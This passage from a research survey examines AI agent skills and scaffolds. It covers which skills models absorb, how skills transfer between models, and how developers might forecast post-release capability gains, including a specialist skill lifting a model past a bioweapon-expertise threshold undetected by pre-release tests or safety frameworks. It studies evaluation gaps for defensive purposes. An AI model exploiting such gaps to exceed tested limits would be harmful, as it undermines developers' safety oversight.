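For each skill, a language model wrote a hidden list of grading items and a task that states a goal but leaves out the skill's content. Another model kept only the items that a competent engineer could not reliably satisfy without information from the skill. An agent then attempted the task several times with the skill and several times without it. U is the average fraction of the remaining items that the agent satisfied without the skill, A is the average fraction with it, and the gain is A − U.

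The table sorts the skills by these scores for Qwen3.6-27B, the main model in the study. It covers the 844 skills whose tasks passed a validity check.

| State | U, without the skill | A, with the skill | Gain | Skills | Right response for this model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Below 0.4 | 0.7 or more | Large | 198 | Keep |
| Internalized | 0.7 or more | 0.7 or more | Near zero | 271 | Retire |
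| Uncovered | Below 0.4 | Below 0.4 | Near zero | 73 | Repair |

Of the other 302 skills, 295 had a score between the thresholds and 7 lowered a high score. A skill is uncovered if the model still can't do the job with it. 82 skills had a perfect score in both conditions and 18 had zero in both, so all 100 had a gain of zero. Repeating the runs does not distinguish these two groups by gain, because a model that always fails has the same gain as one that always succeeds.

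Published methods for pruning skill collections nevertheless tend to use the gain to decide which skills to remove. The rule in *Not All Skills Help*, for example, retires a skill if its average gain is within 0.10 of zero. When Wang and colleagues applied that rule with a single task per skill, it removed 61.3% of the internalized skills and 57.5% of the uncovered ones. Their own rule retires a skill when U is at least 0.8, regardless of its gain. It removed 77.1% of the internalized skills and none of the uncovered ones.

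The zero is true by definition, since an uncovered skill has a U below 0.4. For a fairer comparison, the researchers took 124 skills with two tasks each, classified each skill on one task and applied the rules to the other. The gain rule removed 45% of the uncovered skills, and the rule based on U removed 14%.

Agents often gain nothing from a skill, sometimes because they already pass without it and sometimes because it does not help enough. In an early round of their study of software skills, Han and colleagues found no gain for 39 of 49 skills. For 24 of these, the agent passed every test with and without the skill. For the other 15, it failed some tests equally often in both conditions. Wang and colleagues ran SkillsBench tasks with skills picked by a search of a public collection. The agents failed both with and without the skill in 77% of the comparisons and passed both ways in only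 6%. Most of the zero gains there came from skills that did not help enough, and few came from absorption.

### Checking that another model benefits

A high U can also mislead, because the task may be so easy that no model needs the skill. Wang and colleagues trust a high U only if the skill raises another model's score on the same task by more than 0.1. Such a gain shows that the skill contains something the task requires. Of the 1,165 skills with usable scores, 844 passed this check. Among those with a U of at least 0.8, only 52.6% passed, so nearly half of the apparent internalization came from tasks on which no other model gained more than 0.1.

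The check needs at least one model that still gains from a skill, so it cannot confirm that every model has absorbed that skill. Wang and colleagues suggest including a weaker model in the comparison, which postpones the problem.

Their figures also allow a rough estimate of how many public skills Qwen3.6-27B does not need. They had dropped 859 skills because the model did too well on the tasks. When they wrote new tasks for 115 of these, the model scored at least 0.8 unaided for 69.6% of them, compared with 40.4% of the skills they had kept. Weighting the two groups by size gives an overall share of about 52%. If only half of those high scores are genuine, the share is about a quarter. So this mid-sized model may already have internalized a quarter to a half of the public skills in the sample that they could test.

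One test of retiring skills used tasks written for the skills in SkillsBench, and 59 of these tasks passed every check. Qwen3.6-27B scored at least 0.8 unaided on 18 of them. Deleting the 18 corresponding skills from the benchmark left its average score essentially unchanged (an estimated gain of 0.2 points), while deleting every skill lowered it by 19.1 points. However, deleting the 18 skills affected only 17 of 81 tasks, and on those tasks the data are consistent with a loss of up to about 11 points. Deleting the 31 skills that the gain rule picked did not detectably lower the score either, so this test does not show which rule is better.

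### Verdicts that differ between models

Wang and colleagues applied the 0.8 threshold to all four models. The verdict on whether to retire a skill differed between any two models for 14% to 23% of skills, and it was not the same for all four on 37% of skills. Random variation between runs explains only part of this, since repeating one model's runs changed 5% to 9% of its verdicts. Of the skills that a rule retired for one model, 19% to 32% still worked for another. Deleting a skill from a registry because one model no longer needed it would often take it away from a model that it still helps.

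The choice of task is a larger source of noise. When the researchers replaced a skill's task with another, the correlation between the old and new results was only 0.41 for U scores and 0.15 for gains. A verdict from one task is therefore weak evidence about any particular skill, although averages over hundreds of skills are more reliable.

The study does not measure absorption over time. The four models are about equally good at these tasks, since differences in their overall strength explain only 0.4% of the variation in U. A much stronger model might have absorbed nearly everything that any of these four had.

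### One set of skills, followed through training

*SkillDuet* (Ji, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested a fixed set of skills on a model as it changed. The skills were extracted from the early attempts of a small model, Qwen3-4B, which reinforcement learning then improved over 150 steps. At every step, the model tried each task eight times without the skills and four times with them. Only the attempts without skills were used for training.

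| Training steps | Average gain from the fixed skills |
|---|---|
| 1–50 | +27.0 points |
| 51–100 | +9.6 points |
| 101–150 | −2.0 points |

The gain disappeared although nobody had edited the skills, as expected if the model had absorbed them. But the experiment used one small model and one game-like environment, ALFWorld, where the model does simulated household chores through text commands. The model trained by practicing the same kind of chore that the skills described. General-purpose models get no comparable practice on the subjects of most public skills.

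The small loss at the end may have another cause. The model learned only from attempts without the skills, so prompts containing them became less and less like what it had practised on.

In another of the paper's experiments, Ji and colleagues trained a version of the model with an evolving set of skills in its prompt, and the model came to rely partly on those skills. It solved 97.6% of the tasks with the final skills, 76.7% without them and 75.2% with neutral text of the same length. The skills also did not transfer to another trained version of Qwen3-4B, whose success rate they lowered from 93.8% to 89.8%.

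*SKILLFORGE* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a related pattern in household chores, online shopping and question answering with search. During training, the system retires a skill when the success rate of attempts using it falls too low. Of the 318 retired skills recorded, 57.2% had earlier been successful enough for the system to class them as stable, which the paper calls "delayed obsolescence".

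This is weaker evidence of absorption than it seems, because a model that has fully absorbed a skill should still succeed when the skill is in its context. The success rate would stay high, and the system would keep the skill. The retired skills probably no longer fit the changed model well, or had only looked good at first by luck.

### Do stronger models need less help?

If later models absorb aids, stronger models should gain less from them. But Starace found that stronger Claude models gained more from scaffolds on the harder GAIA questions. Hu and colleagues saw scaffold gains shrink on bug repair but not on larger programming jobs. They suggest that developers may have trained recent models specifically on bug repair, which would mean the models absorbed the scaffold's benefits through practice. Even as the scaffold's advantage on bug repair shrank, the strongest Qwen model used more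 of what it offered, making 72 tool calls per task in the OpenCode scaffold, compared with 40 for the weakest, in about the same number of steps.

Part of the disagreement comes from how gains are measured. If a scaffold raises a weak model's success rate from 20% to 40% and a strong one's from 60% to 75%, the weak model gains more points (20 against 15), but the strong one eliminates a larger share of its failures (37.5% against 25%). In tests of five scaffolds on very small models, *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* reproduced conflicting published conclusions from one set of results by changing the measure. It also found that a larger model did not make up for a bad scaffold. Even at the largest size, the other four scaffolds scored 0.075 to 0.819 below the best.

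The results for skills conflict too. Shaposhnikov and colleagues found larger gains for the smaller models in the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. On the investment tasks of *FinSkillBench*, skills raised the older GPT-4.1's score by 0.405 and GPT-5.4's by 0.091. By contrast, Cheng and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 gained more than the much weaker Qwen3.5-27B in all three of their scaffolds. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* found no reliable difference between small, leading and reasoning models. The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) notes that several studies report larger relative gains for weaker models, but it treats this as a hypothesis because the studies differ in their scaffolds and in how they define a gain.

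The conjecture that a scaffold helps most on tasks near the limit of the model's ability would also explain most of these results for skills. Some models cannot carry out a skill's instructions. In *FinSkillBench*, Phi-4 ran out of turns on nearly every task and Grok 4 often produced malformed answers, so neither could use skills. On harder tasks, skills should therefore help stronger models more. Qwen3.5-27B rarely passed Cheng and colleagues' tasks unaided, while Shaposhnikov and colleagues' tasks were so easy that the leading models had little to gain. No study has tested the conjecture for skills by varying both task difficulty and model strength.

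### Can one model use another's skills?

In *Signal or Noise?*, Yang and Fan (2026) tested whether skills that help one model with web development also help another. They used 31 public skills and 50 projects. Each project was a chain of 20 tasks that built on one another. They judged that 117 of the 1,550 possible skill-project pairs matched. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-Coder-30B attempted each pair three times, and Yang and Fan measured the share of tasks passed within two tries.

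On average, the skills lowered this share by 1.3 to 4.2 points, depending on the model. A skill's effect on one model barely predicted its effect on another. Across the 117 pairs, the correlations between models ranged from −0.08 to +0.12, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none. The skill helped at least one model and hurt at least one other in 74% of the pairs, and it helped all four in only one pair.

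That 1% is about what chance predicts. The four models gained on 30%, 35%, 17% and 36% of the pairs. If the gains were independent, all four would gain together on

0.30 × 0.35 × 0.17 × 0.36 ≈ 0.6% of pairs

Some of the apparent independence is noise, however. Yang and Fan report that Sonnet's overall score moved by about 4 points between repeats of the same test, as much as the effect they were measuring. Single pairs must vary more, because one early failure can end a whole chain of tasks. This noise pushes a correlation towards zero, so the true agreement between models is probably higher than measured.

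Individual cases still show that a skill can suit one model and not another. A skill about databases raised Sonnet's share on one project from 33% to 67%, but cut DeepSeek's from 42% to 20% and Qwen's from 22% to 0%. Yang and Fan also removed the example code from skills in five pairs where skills generally helped. Without the examples, DeepSeek did 8.3 points worse and Sonnet did 15.3 points better. They suggest that the examples kept Sonnet, the stronger model, from using its own better methods.

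Other studies find that skills carry over well between models. In *SkillCommit* (He and Yang, 2026), skills that Qwen3.6-35B wrote from its experience raised the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B's scores by an average of 26.3 points across four reasoning tasks, and skills from GPT-5.4 raised them by 20.8. *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested two spreadsheet skills on six models. The skill based on GPT-5.4's experience helped all six, by 1.8 to 9.5 points. The one based on the experience of Qwen3.5-9B, the weakest model, hurt some of them, including GPT-5.4, which lost 2.0 points. Stronger models did not consistently gain more or less than weaker ones.

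Skills developed by a weak model can help or hinder a stronger one. In *WikiSkill* (2026), skills that Qwen3.5-4B developed for one set of tasks lowered its own score from 30.2% to 28.5% but raised Qwen3.6-27B's from 42.1% to 52.9%. The stronger model could carry out procedures that the weaker one could describe but not follow. On other tasks, the small model's skills included workarounds for its weaknesses, such as keeping Python commands to a single line. These hindered Gemini 3.5 Flash, a stronger model that could have written a complete script.

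Much of the conflict comes from comparing answers to different questions. He and Yang measured whether a whole library raises another model's average, while a correlation between models measures whether the same skills are the best ones for both. A library could add 20 points to every model's average even if each model gained most from different skills. SkillsBench fits this, since its skills raised every model's average even though they helped some models and hurt others on some tasks.

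The way the web-development skills were chosen and used may explain why they lowered the averages. Yang and Fan chose published skills by subject and put the full text into every prompt, so the models could not ignore a skill they didn't need. By contrast, He and Yang started from a model's failures and kept a piece of advice only if the agent solved the case that had produced it when it tried again. In Yang and Fan's tests, the losses were most reliable on easy tasks, which the models mostly did well without help. For Sonnet and Qwen, an irrelevant skill of the same length did about as much damage, so the extra text caused much of their loss.

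Most likely, advice tested against a real failure helps other models that fail in the same way, while a skill that only matches the subject may not help any of them. This is an inference from studies that used different tasks and models. To confirm it, researchers would need to give the same models both kinds of skill on the same tasks.

### Which contents should last longest?

The rest of this argument is inference, because no study has sorted skills by content and followed them across successive model releases.

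A model can learn only what is in its training data. General procedures, such as how to debug a program or review code, appear widely in public text and in records of agents at work, so later models should pick them up quickly. A company's unwritten rule for which river gauges to ignore appears in neither, so a skill that states it should stay useful unless the developer trains on that company's own sessions. Skills that record arbitrary preferences should also last, because a better model can follow a team's naming rule more faithfully but still has to be told what the rule is.

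Gains from skills that supply recent facts should last until the next model with a later training cut-off. If the facts keep changing, it may never be safe to rely on the model's training instead, because they can change again after each cut-off. For example, Hugging Face replaced its `huggingface-cli` command with `hf`, and a skill that gives the new command helps a model trained thoroughly on the old command more than a model with no training on the old one. Skills also need updating, because new software releases make them out of date.

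*SkillCore* relies on a similar division. Liu, Ai and colleagues trained general procedures into the weights but left skills that depend on private interfaces or outside information to load when needed. They chose this split in advance, so it is not evidence about what models absorb by themselves. But their tests suggest that a model trained to work without skills may also stop opening those it still needs. Before training, Qwen3-8B called a skill in 50.0% of test cases that depended on one. After training only on runs with the skills removed, it did so in 13.2%. Adding one run with its skills intact for every four without them restored the rate to 52.6%.

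Some aids may become unnecessary even if later models don't absorb them in training. A later model that was not trained on the flood table may be careful enough to check the table's columns before using them.

Publishing a skill may also shorten its useful life, because anything in an open repository can end up in the next model's training data. Wang and colleagues' estimate suggests that one mid-sized model already covers a good part of what public skills contain. A private collection should therefore stay useful longer than a public one with equally good advice.

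The same reasoning applies to scaffolds. A model can learn to reason step by step or check its work without a reminder, so prompts and loops that enforce these habits should become less useful. Training cannot give a model today's gauge readings or let it run a program without tools, so the parts of a scaffold that provide access should remain useful for any later model.

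## Can either kind of gain be forecast before release?

A developer tests a model with the scaffolds and skills that exist at the time, but people later use it with newer ones too. If the model is close to a dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a weapon, the developer needs to estimate the later gains before deciding how to release it. Developers can roughly estimate the gains from scaffolds. For skills, they can measure what a good one would do in a chosen field, but nobody has a method for predicting when someone will publish it.

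### From an estimated gain to a safety margin

Davidson and colleagues proposed starting protective measures early, as a safety buffer, because a test before release gives only a lower bound on a model's dangerous abilities. One way to create a buffer is to make the test easier to pass. They cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, under which a model passed a task if it succeeded in 10% of its attempts, and reached the threshold if it passed half of the tasks. A model that only just met this standard would still fail most of the time, but nobody had measured how much later enhancement this buffer would cover.

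In METR's example protocol (2024), evaluators improve the agent on practice tasks, run it on hidden ones, and adjust the score for the gains they expect from further work. They then compare the adjusted score with the danger threshold. Their preparation is sufficient if another team could not quickly and predictably do better on the hidden tasks.

The protocol's score is an early kind of time horizon. Evaluators sort tasks into seven levels, where level L holds tasks that take a person between 4^L and 4^(L+1) minutes. They average the success rates within each level and add up the seven averages to get S. The horizon in hours is

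H = 4^S / 60

In one of METR's examples, an agent succeeds on 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of tasks at the five easiest levels and none at the two hardest. S is then 3.34 and the horizon is 1.7 hours.

Suppose a developer judges that a model becomes dangerous at a horizon of 8 hours. METR's year of scaffold work on GPT-4 raised success by 8 points. If later scaffolds raised success by 8 points at every level, S would rise by 7 × 0.08 = 0.56, and the horizon would grow by a factor of 4^0.56 ≈ 2.2. The developer should therefore act when it measures a horizon of 8 / 2.2, or about 3.7 hours. METR's 8-point gain could be due to chance, but its error margins also allow a gain of about 16.5 points. That would increase the horizon fivefold, so the developer should act at 1.6 hours. Both safety margins are probably somewhat too wide, because a scaffold cannot raise a success rate that is already 100%.

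The margin also depends on how long it has to last. A developer that tests again after six months could plan for half the yearly gain and act at about 5.4 hours. If a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't withdraw them, so its margin has to cover all future enhancements.

### A forecast of tenfold growth a year

Open and stolen models motivated Lifland, Becker and Campos to write *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* for SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. They extended the 2023 survey to estimate how fast the total compute-equivalent gain from all available enhancements grows. They published the paper as background to planned experiments and warned that it contains many guesses.

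They listed 19 techniques from May 2020 to October 2023 and estimated each one's gain on an "average task". They treated five kinds of benchmark as most relevant, including mathematics, coding and question answering. If a technique helped with only one of them, they counted a fifth of its gain. WebGPT, a model trained to use a web browser, had a gain of about 20 on question answering. They counted two-fifths of that, or 8, because it might also help a little on other kinds.

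Lifland and colleagues then combined the gains from techniques of the same type. Two gains rarely multiply in full, because techniques often fix the same weakness. To account for this, Lifland and colleagues raised the smaller gain to a power between 0 and 1, which they call composability. At 1 the gains multiply in full, and at 0 the smaller one adds nothing. Scaffolds had a combined gain of 7 before LATS, the tree-search scaffold. LATS had an estimated gain of 20 and a composability of 0.4, so the new total was 20 × 7^0.4 ≈ 44.

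Finally, they sorted the totals for the five types from largest (C₀) to smallest (C₄) and combined them with a general composability of 0.6:

total gain = C₀ × C₁^0.6 × C₂^0.36 × C₃^0.216 × C₄^0.13

Their last totals were 169 for data, 161 for solution choice, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding and 16 for tools. The formula turns these into a total gain of about 45,000, whereas multiplying them in full would give about 860 million. A straight line through the totals over time rises by a factor of ten a year. That rate depends heavily on the assumed composability:

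| Composability between types | Growth in total gain per year |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | About 4-fold |
| 0.45 | About 6-fold |
| 0.6 | 10-fold |
| 0.8 | About 40-fold |

Nobody had measured composability, and Lifland and colleagues chose 0.6 partly by trying a few combinations and seeing what looked right. They also note that the average task has no clear definition and that researchers tend to publish results on benchmarks where their technique does well. A high compute-equivalent gain may only mean that extra training does little for that benchmark. The techniques also use more computing per answer over time, which inflates the trend, while the list omits techniques whose gains nobody could quantify. Lifland and colleagues expect these two errors to roughly cancel out. They also expect diminishing returns for any single model, noting that no enhancement would make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive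 programming.

Lifland and colleagues also include techniques that exceed their own limit of about 100 times the computing per answer. After checking with its developers, they put LATS at around 160, twice the survey's figure, and they list a mathematics verifier at 200. Without LATS, the scaffolding total would be 7 instead of 44.

METR's results suggest slower growth than the forecast. Replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, roughly a tenfold increase in training compute, raised METR's best agent by about 26 points. On the same straight-line assumption, the 8 points from a year of scaffold work are equivalent to about a doubling of training compute (10^(8/26)). In the forecast, the scaffolding total rises from 2 to 44 in the 15 months to October 2023. Much of that rise comes from retrying scaffolds like LATS, which METR could not test. The 35 releases of Qwen Code showed no significant rise.

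For a model that already runs in a good scaffold, a yearly gain between zero and a doubling is therefore a better guess than a tenfold gain. Larger surprises, such as the 36-point gain on CORE-Bench, came from testing a model in a scaffold that suited it badly. Evaluators can make such surprises less likely by trying several scaffolds before release, including the developer's own product.

### Would such a forecast cover skills?

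Averaging over tasks hides the gains from skills that matter most. Suppose a skill raises the pass rate by 60 percentage points on one kind of task, which makes up one in a thousand of all tasks. The average rises by 0.06 points, too little for any benchmark to detect. If the task is part of making a weapon, the developer needs to know about the 60-point gain. Gains this concentrated do occur. On SkillsBench, the ten tasks that skills helped most accounted for almost half of the total gain.

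The arrival of skills is also harder to predict. Many research groups look for better general techniques, so progress can be fairly steady even if each group's success depends on luck. A specialist skill appears only if someone with the knowledge chooses to write it down and publish it. The growth of public collections is a poor guide to when that will happen, because so many of the additions are copies or cover software.

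A simple calculation shows what this does to a safety margin. Suppose that, for one dangerous field, a decisive skill appears on average once in five years and adds 60 points. The chance that it appears within a year is

1 − e^(−0.2) ≈ 18%

The expected gain over the year is 0.18 × 60, or about 11 points, but the actual gain is either 0 or 60. A margin of 11 points is unnecessary in 82% of cases and 49 points too small in the rest. A margin of 60 points would be safe but would restrict many harmless models. With ten such fields that develop independently, the chance that at least one gets its skill within the year is 1 − e^(−2), or 86%. Someone who knew the rates could therefore forecast that a jump is likely in at least one field, but not which field it will be.

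Measuring gains in training compute causes a further difficulty. If a skill contains facts that are in no training data, no amount of training compute would match its effect, so its compute-equivalent gain is undefined. Lifland and colleagues partly anticipated this, suggesting that enhancements may help far more than scaling does with advanced expertise, and that forecasts should perhaps allow a small chance of very large gains.

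The 2023 survey included narrow enhancements, and Davidson and colleagues expected similar techniques to spread to other subjects, such as instructions for biological experiments. This is a good reason to expect narrow gains in general, but the forecast still fails because counting a narrow gain at a fifth or two-fifths of its size removes the information about where it occurs.

Evaluators don't have to predict when a skill will be published, because they can write it themselves. The guidelines that accompany the protocol (METR, 2024) aim to measure everything a model could probably do with a plausible amount of enhancement, partly because someone may modify or prompt the model after release. For skills, the developer would hire specialists in each dangerous field to write the best skill they can, give it directly to the agent, and compare the agent's score with the threshold. The work is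 manageable because there are few such fields. Google, for example, tracks misuse in weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and manipulation.

This would replace much of the guesswork with a measurement, but the result would still be a lower bound on what the best skill could do. GPT 5.2 scored 27.9% with one set of skills and 90.0% with another on the same health tasks, so a single attempt by one team could miss most of the possible gain. Several specialists working separately would come closer to the best result, but they could not include facts that nobody knew at the time, such as a software flaw discovered a year later. A later scaffold may also make better use of the same skill file.

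Davidson and colleagues add that a developer may need a smaller buffer if it monitors how people use the model. When a model runs on the developer's servers, the developer receives the text of any loaded skill with the user's request, so it could in principle notice a dangerous skill in use. It cannot monitor a model whose weights are public in this way.

### What developers promise to re-test

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that have published a frontier safety framework, a policy on how the company tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them.

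Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google sets an alert threshold below each dangerous capability level, which should give warning if a model might reach that level before the next full assessment. Google tries to test models with suitable scaffolding and extra computing to estimate what systems built on them will be able to do. It may also test more often, or move the threshold, if progress is fast enough to use up the buffer between the threshold and the dangerous level. This buffer is the safety margin in practice, but Google does not publish its size or how it estimates future gains.

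Google fully assesses each new frontier model before its first release. For later versions, it checks for a material change in capability after each round of post-training, and repeats the full assessment if the change could undermine its case that the risk is acceptable. An outsider's scaffold or skill does not create a new version of the model, so it does not trigger this check. The check also draws on general benchmarks, where a large gain in one narrow field would barely show. Google monitors its models after release and uses what it learns, so a dangerous skill could still lead to new tests, but there is no rule for when this must happen.

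In AI research, Google does not expect outsiders to put much more effort than its own staff into getting results from its models, so it may use its own progress as evidence. That is reasonable for scaffolds and programming, where Google has many experts, but it would be a weaker argument in fields where most of the expertise is outside the company.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies more on written argument. The company says it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It publishes Risk Reports that assess its models' abilities and safeguards together, and it aims to have outside experts review them. One of its thresholds concerns AI systems that can replace the scarce human expertise needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. A skill can pass on expertise, so a model below that threshold might cross it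 when given a skill file written by a specialist. Whether a Risk Report covers this case depends on what Anthropic decides to test.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve companies on 65 criteria. Most of their frameworks contained little about later gains, and seven of the twelve scored 10% or less on how post-training enhancements affect capability tests. Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, at 50%. Microsoft had promised to re-evaluate models at least every six months to account for progress in fine-tuning and tools.

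Seven companies also scored 10% or less on how often they test. Anthropic got full marks for setting intervals in both time and computing power, and the South Korean company Naver got 90% for testing every three months or after a sixfold increase in performance. Ten companies scored 10% or less on tracking outside changes, such as the falling cost of getting more out of a model. Stelling and colleagues scored the companies' documents, not their behaviour. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.

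For skills, a fixed schedule is the most useful of these triggers. A trigger based on training never catches a new skill, but a re-test every six months does, even if nobody at the company has heard of the skill, as long as the testers search the public collections and install what they find.

Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) make the same criticism for scaffolds in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*. They write that developers already test with strong scaffolds, but that training events largely determine when they test again. They consider an agent that revises its own work. If each round improves quality and quality cannot exceed 1, the total gain cannot exceed 1 minus the starting quality, so the gains per round must shrink towards zero. With a fixed scaffold, the agent levels off at whatever quality that scaffold allows. A new tool may raise that level without changing the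 weights, up to a final limit set by the model. A developer that sees gains shrinking could therefore be wrong to conclude that the model can do little better.

They assume, but do not demonstrate, that a rewritten scaffold can raise the level. In their runs on 55 software tasks, the average gain per round for Anthropic's Sonnet fell from 0.156 to 0.068 to 0.029. The decline fits the argument, but the remaining tasks became fewer and harder with each round. Human programmers working before AI tools existed showed a similar slowdown, so the cause of the decline is uncertain.

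To settle it, they propose an experiment, which they have not run, that keeps one model fixed and adds scaffolding in stages. The agent would start with no tools, then gain the ability to run tests, then to search code, and finally to write tools and keep them for later rounds. At each stage, researchers would count the tasks that the agent solves at least once in many attempts. If the count never rises, better scaffolds of this kind do not extend what the model can do, and watching for new training is enough.

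### One frozen model and a growing registry

A similar experiment would measure the uplift from public skills directly. Researchers would keep the model weights, scaffold and tasks fixed and test the agent with copies of a public registry from, say, the first day of each month since the format appeared. Because only the registry changes, any rise in the pass rate beyond chance must come from it.

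An open-weight model would be the safest choice because nobody can alter it during the study. The scaffold and its search tool should stay at one version, or improvements in search would be mistaken for improvements in skills. Each snapshot needs two tests. In the first, the agent searches the collection itself, which shows what an ordinary user would gain. In the second, people give the agent the best skill in the snapshot, which shows what a determined user could gain. A large gap between the two results would mean that the know-how is public but agents are not finding it.

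Reconstructing past snapshots is hard. The repository dates that Li and colleagues used are unreliable, and date 153 skills to before Anthropic announced the format. GitHub commit histories are a better source because they show the text of each file on a given day. Huang and colleagues call for skills with fully traceable histories, partly so that maintainers can work out why a skill changed and where it fails. Repositories that their owners have deleted would still be missing, so reconstructed snapshots would be smaller than the originals. Researchers could avoid this problem in future by saving a full copy each month.

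The tasks need to be chosen just as carefully, because people publish skills for well-known benchmarks. The flood skills from SkillsBench, for example, are already in a public registry. If the researchers used SkillsBench, later snapshots would contain the benchmark's own skills, and the score would jump for reasons unrelated to ordinary work. Private tasks chosen without looking at existing skills would prevent this.

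The study would also have to be large. With 87 tasks and three attempts at each, the margin of error on a difference is about 8.5 points, and it shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks. To detect the 2.5-point average gain estimated earlier for a user who relies on search, researchers would need about (8.5 / 2.5)² ≈ 12 times as many tasks, or roughly 1,000. Comparing the same tasks across snapshots would reduce that number somewhat. Detecting a large jump in a single field would take far fewer tasks, provided that researchers report each field separately.

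The researchers should also report the pass rate without skills, because a gain of zero is ambiguous on its own. Wang and colleagues conclude that a registry should judge skills by this rate, separately for each model it serves. Anyone repeating the study with a newer model would have to measure the rate again.

Nobody appears to have published this experiment for a public registry. The closest work is *From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills* (2026), which compares two versions of an agent over time as it operates desktop programs. One version builds its own skill library as it works, and the other's library stays empty. After a warm-up in which both libraries were empty, the version with the growing library scored higher in all four programs, by 5.7 to 18.6 points.

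The warm-up shows why a baseline matters. With the media player VLC, the gap grew from 4.7 points before either agent had any skills to 18.6 points. With the word processor Writer, it grew from 9.1 to 11.8, so most of that gap cannot be credited to skills. Each condition had only one run per program, and the gains did not rise steadily. The skills came from the agent's own experience, so the study cannot show how much skills contributed by other people over a year would add.
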